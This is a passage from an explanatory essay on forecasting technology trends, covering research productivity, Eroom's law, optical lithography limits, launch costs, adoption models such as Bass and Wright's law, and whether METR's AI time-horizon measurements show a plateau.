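Build time explains more. If engineers have to finish one machine before they can learn from it, they get two rounds of learning in 30 years when each machine takes 15 years to build, and ten rounds when each takes three. Large units also make each mistake expensive. A company can scrap a faulty batch of solar panels, but the South Carolina utilities lost $9 billion on one site. Long construction also gives regulators time to change the rules before a plant is finished, as they did after 1979.

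It also helps if engineers can isolate the fault. The Farnborough test reproduced the Comet's failure and showed what a safe cabin had to withstand. No single test could show that a nuclear plant was safe enough, so regulators added requirements across the whole design. They also paused licensing for all reactor designs, whereas the authorities in 1954 grounded only the Comet and left Boeing free to continue.

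Substitutes can help end a technology trend or help it continue. A utility that cancelled a reactor could burn coal and sell the same electricity, so it lost little by giving up. Airlines could go back to propellers, but they would lose the speed that made jets attractive. Engineers who gave up on longer cantilever bridges could build longer spans another way, so spans kept growing.

We can't tell from four famous cases how much each condition matters, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. Build time and unit cost seem the most important, since tokamaks stalled for decades without a fatal accident or much public opposition.

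## How slowing trends are kept going

Engineers who run into a limit can put more people and money into the existing technology, or they can switch to a new one. Both approaches have kept trends going for decades after experts expected them to end.

### More researchers for the same growth

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues split the growth rate of a technology into two parts:

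growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The paper measures effort as research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Productivity is the percentage growth per researcher. If productivity halves, an industry needs twice as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

Under Moore's law, transistor counts grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so research productivity fell 18-fold. The size of the fall depends on which companies' research is counted, but even the most cautious estimate is eightfold. The table uses figures from the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues.

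| Field | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Survival of breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

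The crop figures count only research on seeds. Adding research on pesticides and weedkillers makes the falls smaller, and for cotton it turns the fall into a rise. In medicine, effort is measured by the number of published clinical trials, a crude measure because trials vary so much in size. Each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. But productivity in cancer research had risen in the ten years before 1985, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder.

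According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up using the same method found a similar pattern outside the United States. Bloom and colleagues also note that established companies may be spending more on research that only protects their market position, which would be a less gloomy explanation for some of the decline.

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. If progress is counted in transistors instead, each chip researcher added roughly 160,000 times as many per year in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that their paper's title would have been more accurate if it had asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are still the right measure for extrapolation, because the forecaster wants to know whether exponential growth will continue.

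### What happens if effort stops growing

Harder research doesn't by itself imply stagnation, as the essay *Draft for comment* points out. Bloom and colleagues describe the difficulty with a number β, which measures how quickly productivity falls as the technology improves. If A is the level of the technology and S is research effort, then

growth rate of A = αA^(−β) × S

where α is a constant. For A to grow at a steady rate, S must grow β times as fast. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and at over 3 for the US economy. Chip research therefore gets harder unusually slowly for each percentage point of progress. Its productivity fell so far because the industry made so much progress.

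With a β of 0.2, the chip industry needs about 7% more research effort every year to keep up growth of 35%. Suppose it stops hiring and holds effort constant. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of 0.35/(1 + 0.07t) after t years:

| Years after effort stops growing | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 21% | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 15% | 4.8 years |

Over those 20 years, transistor counts would rise about 80-fold instead of 1,000-fold. That would be a stall, but a gradual one, quite unlike the sudden stop in clock speeds. (If AI does some of the research, effort can grow without more people.)

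### Drug discovery

Drug companies also kept new drug approvals in the United States at around 20 to 30 a year by spending more and more on each one. The number approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, according to Jack Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. That is a halving about every nine years. In 2012, Scannell and colleagues named the pattern Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards.

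Meanwhile, many drug research tools were getting much better. The cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than the cost of computing, and laboratories learned to test huge numbers of compounds. Scannell thinks these tools sped up the wrong step, because the main obstacle in drug discovery is a lack of good ways to predict, before human trials, whether a compound will help patients.

Researchers found effective drugs for illnesses that had good animal models, such as bacterial infections and high blood pressure. The patents on those drugs then expired, and generic copies now sell for around a tenth of the original price. Over 90% of American prescriptions are for generics. A new drug for the same illness has to beat a cheap one that already works, so companies have moved on to illnesses such as advanced Alzheimer's disease, which have poor laboratory models. On this account, good ideas for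 drugs may be as easy to find as ever, but finding one worth selling has become harder. Safety and ethical standards have also risen since the 1950s, when doctors experimented on patients in ways that would cause horror today.

The decline stopped around 2010. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* reports that approvals averaged 25 a year in 2000–2010, 34 in 2011–2017 and about 50 in 2018–2024, with 46 in 2025. Scannell calls the recovery in productivity modest compared with the earlier fall. The recovery also came partly from drugs for rare diseases, which genetic methods have made easier to study, so the average new drug has fewer potential patients. Developing a drug is still very expensive. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, put the average at $879 million for 2000–2018, including failures and the cost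 of capital.

### Optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical, called a resist. To fit more transistors on a chip, they have to print smaller features. The smallest feature a machine can print is

k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the resist and on how well the factory controls the process.

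In the late 1970s, experts thought they could work out the limit of this method from physics. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructs their reasoning. They took k to be 1 and the shortest practical wavelength to be about 240 nanometres (nm). A larger NA gives a sharper image but reduces the depth of focus, the distance above and below the silicon within which the image stays sharp. That depth is 0.5 × wavelength / NA². Chipmakers wanted it to be three times the size of the smallest feature, and setting 0.5/NA² equal to 3/NA gives an NA of about 0.167. They therefore calculated a limit of 240/0.167, or about 1,440 nm.

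The formula was right, but engineers were able to lower k and raise NA. Canon and Nikon developed much better lenses. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus only as large as the feature itself, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Better resists and process control brought k down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. The table shows what the formula gives for these values and includes later machines.

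| Machine or forecast | Wavelength (nm) | NA | k | Smallest feature (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s machines | 436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2,600 |
| Limit predicted around 1978 | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| With lenses of about 1990 | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 |
| With the best resists as well | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Immersion machines, 2000s | 193 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 38 |
| Extreme ultraviolet, 2019 | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 |
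| Newest extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 8 |

Immersion lithography machines, which have water between the lens and the silicon, print features about 38 times smaller than the limit predicted around 1978. Shorter wavelengths contributed a factor of only 1.2. The rest came from the numerical aperture (NA) and the process factor k, which the experts had expected to change little.

Later forecasts failed in the same way. When Henderson wrote in 1994, experts put the limit of optical lithography at about 200 nm and expected a replacement within three or four years. Griff Resor, in a trade magazine, recalls a roadmap that had optical lithography ending before features reached 100 nm. It listed four possible successors, using electrons, ions, X-rays or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. By December 2002, factories were routinely printing lines narrower than 200 nm with ordinary ultraviolet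 lasers, as Hogan (2002) reported in *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?* Hogan also reported that the industry expected the most advanced machines to use EUV by the end of the decade.

Chipmakers first used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in mass production in 2019. Until then, they kept shrinking features with older machines by printing a single layer in several passes. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the newest model costs more than $350 million.

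The other candidates never replaced optical lithography. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1,000 to 1,500 nm, but optical machines improved so much that by 1994 X-ray machines had to reach 100 nm to be worth buying. Electron beams seemed even more promising. Fabian Pease, an electrical engineer, notes that researchers had used one to make a 10 nm feature by about 1963. But electron beams write a pattern bit by bit, which is too slow for mass production. Pease concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better to displace an established one. Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* reports that electron beams did find a use in making masks, which helped keep optical lithography going.

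### Disk drives

Clayton Christensen studied disk-drive makers in 1992 and found that engineers at different companies disagreed about where the limit was. Drives of the 1970s read and wrote data with heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. IBM judged that ferrite was running out and switched to thin-film heads in 1979. Fujitsu and Hitachi stayed with ferrite and stored data much more densely than IBM had with it. All three companies faced the same physics, so IBM had reached the limit of its own designs.

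As Henderson recounts, Christensen also warned that such judgements can be self-fulfilling. A company that believes a technology has reached its limit moves its engineers elsewhere, and the technology then stops improving.

*Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) goes further, arguing that strategy, not physics, limits how far a technology gets. Its main example is two electric-car companies that started with similar batteries. Better Place built stations to swap the batteries then available, sold fewer than 1,500 cars and closed in 2013. Tesla kept working on the batteries, whose cost fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. The argument seems overstated, since many other companies helped bring battery costs down, and no strategy could have changed the leakage current that stopped chip voltages from falling. Still, when a company describes a limit, it is worth asking whether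 the limit comes from the technology or from the company's own strategy.

### Rocket launches

A trend can stall when no successor technology is ready, as the cost of reaching orbit did. NASA's Harry Jones estimated in 2018 that launching a kilogram cost about $18,500 on average from 1970 to 2000, with no clear downward trend. The Saturn V Moon rocket of the 1960s had been considerably cheaper per kilogram.

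The Space Shuttle was supposed to be the successor. It was largely reusable, and NASA planned around 50 flights a year. But crews had to inspect and repair each Shuttle extensively between flights, and NASA never flew more than nine missions in a year. Jones estimates that launching a kilogram on the Shuttle cost $54,500, about three times the average.

SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew in 2010. By 2018 its list price was about $2,700 a kilogram with the booster discarded. SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015 and first reused one in March 2017, so most of the fall in price came before reuse, from cheaper design and manufacturing. The list price has since risen slightly. Reuse cut SpaceX's own costs. In 2020 Elon Musk put the cost of each extra launch at about $15 million, against a list price of around $60 million. Reuse also let the company launch far more often, more than 130 times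 in 2024. Launch costs resumed their fall after a pause of about 40 years, but SpaceX has not yet passed much of the saving from reuse on to customers.

### Can forecasters count on a successor?

The examples give some support to Modis's view that lulls separate one burst of growth from the next. Launch costs stagnated for decades, and the first attempt at a successor raised them. Even lithography is weaker evidence for successors than it looks, because from the late 1970s until 2019 the trend continued through improvements to the old technology, while billions of dollars went into replacements that failed or came late. If optical lithography really had stopped at 1,440 nm, no successor would have been ready.

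But the same history weakens the case for predicting a stall from the limits of one technology. Experts in lithography understood the physics and had good data, yet their predictions of a stall were wrong for 25 years. Famous cases are not a fair sample, though, and the clock-speed limit was real. The two cases differ in how many ways around the limit remained. Lithographers could still change the lens, the resist and the factory, whereas chip designers had no comparable options once the voltage stopped falling.

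### What a forecaster should ask

A forecaster who expects a successor to continue a trend should check whether it already works in the laboratory. If it doesn't, it will probably be a long time coming, because even successors that worked took many years to reach the market:

| Successor | Early demonstration | Wide commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Electron-beam chip printing | Early 1960s | Never, except for masks and small batches |
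| EUV lithography | Mid-1980s | 2019 |
| Rockets that land upright for reuse | 1993, at low altitude | 2017 |
| Heat-assisted disk recording | 2012, at high density | 2024 |

All of these are machines that need factories and suppliers. New software can spread much faster. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later.

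Whether a trend continues also depends on whether someone will pay for it. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which all needed EUV, bought shares in ASML and helped fund its research. NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract for cargo flights in 2008, when the company was close to bankruptcy. Supersonic airliners had working prototypes but too few buyers, and the successor to the tokamaks of the 1990s waited decades for money.

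If there is no successor, the trend depends on research effort, so a forecaster needs to know how fast that effort must grow and whether the industry can afford it. In the early 1960s, drug companies' profits were about twice their research spending. Scannell reports that their research spending now exceeds their profits. Sertkaya and colleagues found that research spending rose from 11.9% of sales in 2008 to 17.7% in 2019. At that growth rate, it would reach half of sales by about 2048, and companies also have to pay to make and sell their drugs. Long before then, either research will have to become more productive or spending will have to grow more slowly.

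## How slowly technologies spread, and what that does to progress

People often take decades to adopt technologies that already work well. Slow adoption may also slow a technology's improvement, because most companies pay for research out of sales, but some technologies have improved quickly with almost no customers.

### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published an equation for how a new product spreads:

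dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have adopted the product, dF/dt is how fast that share is rising, and 1 − F is the share who have not adopted yet. Each year a fraction p of these remaining people adopt on their own initiative, for example after seeing an advertisement. A further fraction, qF, adopt because other people have, and this fraction grows with the number of users. If p is zero, the equation gives a logistic curve.

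Typical values for consumer products are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38.

| Year | Share who have adopted | Adopting per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 23% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 44% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 65% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 81% | 6.3% |
| 15 | 97% | 1.1% |

First-time sales peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. Here that is 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual users have the product. First-time sales then fall, even though the number of users is still rising.

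The result depends heavily on the few people who start without waiting for others. If p is ten times smaller, at 0.003, the peak comes after 12.6 years instead of 6.2. The model doesn't explain why p and q differ between products, and it needs the number of eventual users as an input. Forecasters who estimate that number from early sales have the same problem as anyone who fits an S-curve before its midpoint.

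### Hybrid corn

The economist Zvi Griliches wrote the classic study of why some people adopt a technology sooner than others. He looked at American farmers who switched to hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that became commercially available in the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to adoption in each area and then tried to explain why the curves differed. The estimates below come from the thesis behind that article, also titled *Hybrid Corn*. The ceiling is the share of corn land on which farmers would eventually plant hybrids.

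| State | Year hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100% |
| Nebraska | 1939 | 7 | 97% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 13 | 80% |
| Texas | 1944 | 8 | 78% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 9 | 80% |

Southern farmers adopted hybrids late mainly because good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region's climate, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to sell the most.

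Once hybrid seed was available, farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reports that hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more almost everywhere. On land that produced 50 bushels an acre, that meant 8 to 10 extra bushels, but on land that produced 20 it meant only 3 or 4, for seed that cost about the same. Even in Iowa, hardly any farmers planted only hybrids the first time. They tested the seed on a small part of their land, where a large gain is easier to notice than a small one.

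Griliches also tried and failed to explain the differences between states by standards of living. But he warned that poor farmers and poor corn land went together so closely that the data could hardly separate their effects. His best evidence for profit as the explanation came from the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor but still adopted slowly, because hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

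The ceilings could also change, because better hybrids could make the switch profitable on land where it had not been. Improvements in a technology can therefore speed up its spread. Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with the logistic curve, because it treats adoption as a function of time alone. In an appendix to his thesis, he tried a model in which profitability drives adoption directly.

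### How long technologies take to reach other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extends this work to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years.

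| Technology | Invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and most people there may start using it much later. Once a technology has arrived, developing economies on average use it only about half as intensively as advanced ones.

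Lags have probably become shorter, but the table overstates the trend. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that had not adopted 4G by then are left out. 4G was also an upgrade to existing networks, whereas railways had to be built from scratch.

Slow users account for only part of the lag. Solar power's lag is measured from 1954, when the first practical silicon cell appeared, but that cell was far too expensive for ordinary electricity. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) cites a study of 30 American products that took an average of 30 years to get from invention to the market and another 14 before sales took off, so two-thirds of the delay came before anyone could buy the product. In the paper's own sample of 16 energy technologies, the early period of experiments and small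 markets lasted 22 years on average, and was shorter for technologies that could directly replace an existing one.

### Electric motors in factories

A technology can also be in use for decades before it does much good. The best-known example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. People who expect AI to spread like a "normal technology" often have cases like this in mind.

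*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories changed. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. Workers had to place the machines in rows beneath the shafts, and if a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

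American factories began using electric motors in about 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The switch could save fuel, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% fuel saving would have cut total costs by less than 1%.

In the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off one department while the others kept working, and put related machines together. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, but this saving was small compared with total costs.

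The large gains came from putting a motor on every machine. This took five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the machines in groups, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But managers could then arrange machines in the order they were used, so materials travelled less. Without overhead shafts, cranes could move heavy parts anywhere in the building, and roofs could be lighter. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, reported that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

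Engineers therefore knew about the gains by 1901, but electric motors provided only 25% of the power for factory machinery in 1909. The share reached 78% in 1929. David blamed the delay mainly on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", in a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Fast-growing industries built electric factories first, while others waited until their old multi-storey steam factories wore out. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new plants, and electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914.

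*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 2003) shows that the effect on the economy came late. Output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David calculated that growth in motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration, although industries that bought more motors may also have been modernising in other ways.

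Some factories gained much earlier. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) finds that in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output compared with those who did not. It links delays in adoption to power transmission and finance, which suggests that some owners wanted electricity but could not get it or pay for the change.

### The productivity J-curve

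In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argued that computers, like motors, needed new skills, organisations and rules, which usually take decades to develop. He added that the statistics become less reliable during such a change because they measure new kinds of products poorly.

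*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes a related effect, in which measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J, as firms adopt a new technology. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year, and it assigns ten of them to spend two years reorganising its work around the technology. Output falls to 90 units a year while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten workers are producing a better way of working, but the statistics don't count that as output. When they return to their old jobs, the firm makes 115 units a year. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, which overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is the return on two years of uncounted investment.

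Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, once they included uncounted investment connected with computer hardware and software. The estimate is uncertain because they had to infer that investment partly from companies' stock-market values.

The J-curve also makes failures hard to recognise early, because a technology that will eventually raise productivity and one that never will can both involve high spending and little gain at first. David warned that the gains are not assured and that firms waste resources on approaches that don't work. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, as he hoped, but it slowed again after about 2004.

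### Wright's law

Slow adoption clearly delays a technology's benefits. Whether it also slows improvement in the technology depends partly on the experience curve, also called Wright's law, which ties unit cost to cumulative production. Theodore Wright described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. In logarithms, the law says that

yearly fall in cost = ω × yearly growth in cumulative production

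where ω is constant for a given technology. A 20% fall in cost per doubling corresponds to an ω of 0.32.

The table shows what a product with that ω and an initial cost of $100 would cost after 20 years at different speeds of adoption. In the last row, cumulative production had been doubling every two years before yearly production stopped growing.

| Adoption | Doublings in 20 years | Cost after 20 years |
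|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production doubles every 2 years | 10 | $11 |
| Cumulative production doubles every 10 years | 2 | $64 |
| Yearly production stops growing | 3 | $51 |

Cost falls by about 11% a year with fast adoption and about 2% a year with slow adoption. If adoption starts fast but the market then fills up, cost falls at the fast rate at first, but by only 1.4% a year by year 20. If Wright's law is causal, a market that fills up will slow the fall in cost even if engineers haven't reached a physical limit.

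### How well Wright's law forecasts

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested the law on 51 of the technologies Farmer and Lafond had used to test time trends. They again made forecasts from past dates and compared them with what happened. The cost of solar modules fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

Wright's law did only slightly better than a simple time trend, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it a large advantage by using actual future production figures in its forecasts. Forecasters normally have to predict production too, and the earlier forecast of solar use was wrong even though the forecast of its cost was fairly accurate.

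The two methods perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially, and adding it up over many years smooths out the fluctuations. If production grows by about 10% a year, with typical swings of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points. Cumulative production then grows at an almost constant rate, so the data can't show whether it or the passage of time is driving costs. The data also came from published studies of experience curves, which probably favours technologies that fit those curves.

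### Does production cause costs to fall?

Lower costs also increase sales, which can make production seem to reduce costs more than it does. Suppose university research cuts a product's cost by 10% a year, and each 1% fall in price increases sales by 2%. Production then grows by about 20% a year. Plotting cost against cumulative production would give an experience curve in which cost falls by 29% per doubling, even though manufacturers have learned nothing from making the product. Subsidising sales would not make the cost fall any faster.

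Milk shows how misleading the calculation can be. In the data Lafond and colleagues used, dairy performance (their substitute for cost) improved by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7%. Taken literally, these rates mean that each doubling of cumulative production would cut costs by 83%. More plausibly, better breeding and feed raised milk yields regardless of how much milk farmers had already produced.

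Wartime production provides a better test, because armies order weapons for reasons that have little to do with price. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War and attributed the fall in costs about equally to growing production experience and to a trend that would have continued anyway. If that holds more widely, slow adoption would slow the fall in costs considerably but not stop it.

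### Progress before a mass market

Adoption can matter more for a technology's cost than for its frontier capability, because engineers can improve the best version without producing many units. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found significant improvements in technologies with little accumulated production. Fusion is an extreme case. Governments paid for the research, so tokamaks improved rapidly until the mid-1980s even though nobody has ever bought electricity from one.

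Buyers of one product can also pay for progress that later benefits another. Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991, mainly for portable electronics, and their cost per unit of energy had fallen by about 97% by 2018. For almost all of that time, electric cars were a small share of the car market, and buyers of camcorders, laptops and phones were paying for the improvement. Sales of electric cars were therefore a poor guide to the prospects of car batteries.

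Solar cells show that performance and cost can improve at different rates within a single technology. The best silicon cells converted 6% of sunlight into electricity in 1954 and almost 25% by 1999, when the world had only about 1 GW of solar capacity. Since then, capacity has grown more than 2,000-fold and the price of solar modules has fallen by more than 90%, while the record efficiency for silicon cells has risen only to about 28%, close to the physical limit.

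## Whether measured AI capability is levelling off

Frontier AI capability was still growing quickly in November 2026, judging by METR's time horizons. In February, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had argued from the same series that a plateau might be close, but the next models scored well above their curve. METR's measurements have real weaknesses, though, and are a poor guide to how AI performs on messy everyday work.

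### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A program scores the answers.

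METR pays skilled people to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If it has no usable times, it substitutes an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, h is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is also an S-curve, but over task length, whereas the argument about a plateau concerns how h changes from year to year.

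Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In 2025 the 80% horizon was typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.86. At that β, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed on about 88% of six-minute tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between them. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

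Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026 METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and tested 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time over different periods:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
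| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first figure in the last column uses old estimates for the earliest models.) The recent doubling times are shorter than the earlier ones. Under steady exponential growth, all the rows would be about the same, and an approaching plateau would make the recent doubling times longer. But the estimates clearly depend on the choice of tasks, since switching to the new set lowered them by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

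### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's original estimates for the 15 models that had set records. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future.

METR's estimates from around that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 for xAI's Grok 4. The fitted ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point, so it must be near 200 minutes.

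Their second model treats capability as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is a language model's ability before developers train it to reason step by step, and "reasoning" is the ability that training adds. Each follows its own logistic curve over time. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Progress would then flatten unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

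### Why a product of S-curves can look exponential

In this invented example, base ability has a ceiling of 100 and an inflection point in year 4. Reasoning eventually multiplies base ability by 50 and has its inflection point in year 8.

| Year | Base | Multiplier from reasoning | Product | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | |
| 2 | 12 | 1.1 | 13 | 7.3-fold |
| 4 | 50 | 1.9 | 94 | 7.0-fold |
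| 6 | 88 | 6.8 | 603 | 6.4-fold |
| 8 | 98 | 26 | 2,504 | 4.2-fold |
| 10 | 100 | 44 | 4,405 | 1.8-fold |
| 12 | 100 | 49 | 4,910 | 1.1-fold |

The product grows at a nearly constant rate for six years, although base ability has almost stopped improving by the end of that period. Someone who saw only the product would think one steady process was driving its growth. Growth then collapses because no third technology takes over.

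The "1 +" in the formula means that the arrival of reasoning can speed growth up, because reasoning has almost no effect until it is good enough to matter. In a plain product of logistic curves, percentage growth can only fall, because each curve's percentage growth falls from the start. Ge and colleagues prove that for k equally steep curves with evenly spaced inflection points, the product's percentage growth starts at k times that of a single curve and loses roughly one curve's contribution at each inflection point.

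This is close to Kurzweil's picture of successive S-curves, but without his confidence that the next one will arrive. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether the next curve will come.

### How good was the fit?

Fifteen models is a small sample, and Ge and colleagues measured errors on the same data they had used to fit the curves. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Measuring errors in minutes rather than as percentages puts the exponential at a disadvantage, because METR had fitted it to the logarithms of the horizons.

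Measuring errors in minutes also means that the early models barely affect the fit. A 10% error on the newest model in the sample, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, counts as 17 minutes. GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes, so a curve that puts it at nearly zero is off by only five minutes. The fitted curve seems to do this. In a rough reconstruction, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes that passes through 173 in November 2025 would give GPT-4 a horizon of a few seconds in March 2023, which would be a huge error on a logarithmic scale.

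Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison between the models unfair, point out that theirs has more parameters, and say they are not offering a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too. They are right to warn against treating a good exponential fit as proof, but their inflection points are as fragile as the forecasts they criticise, because any ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

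### What the next models scored

Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15, had already passed the fitted ceiling. METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for it in December 2025, though this was very uncertain, with a range of 110 to 1,268 minutes.

OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper came out, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. Scott Alexander put the paper first in a list of S-curves that people had seen too early, ahead of the official solar forecasts. He objects in Astral Codex Ten that an exponential's eventual bend need not come at "the exact moment you're doing your analysis".

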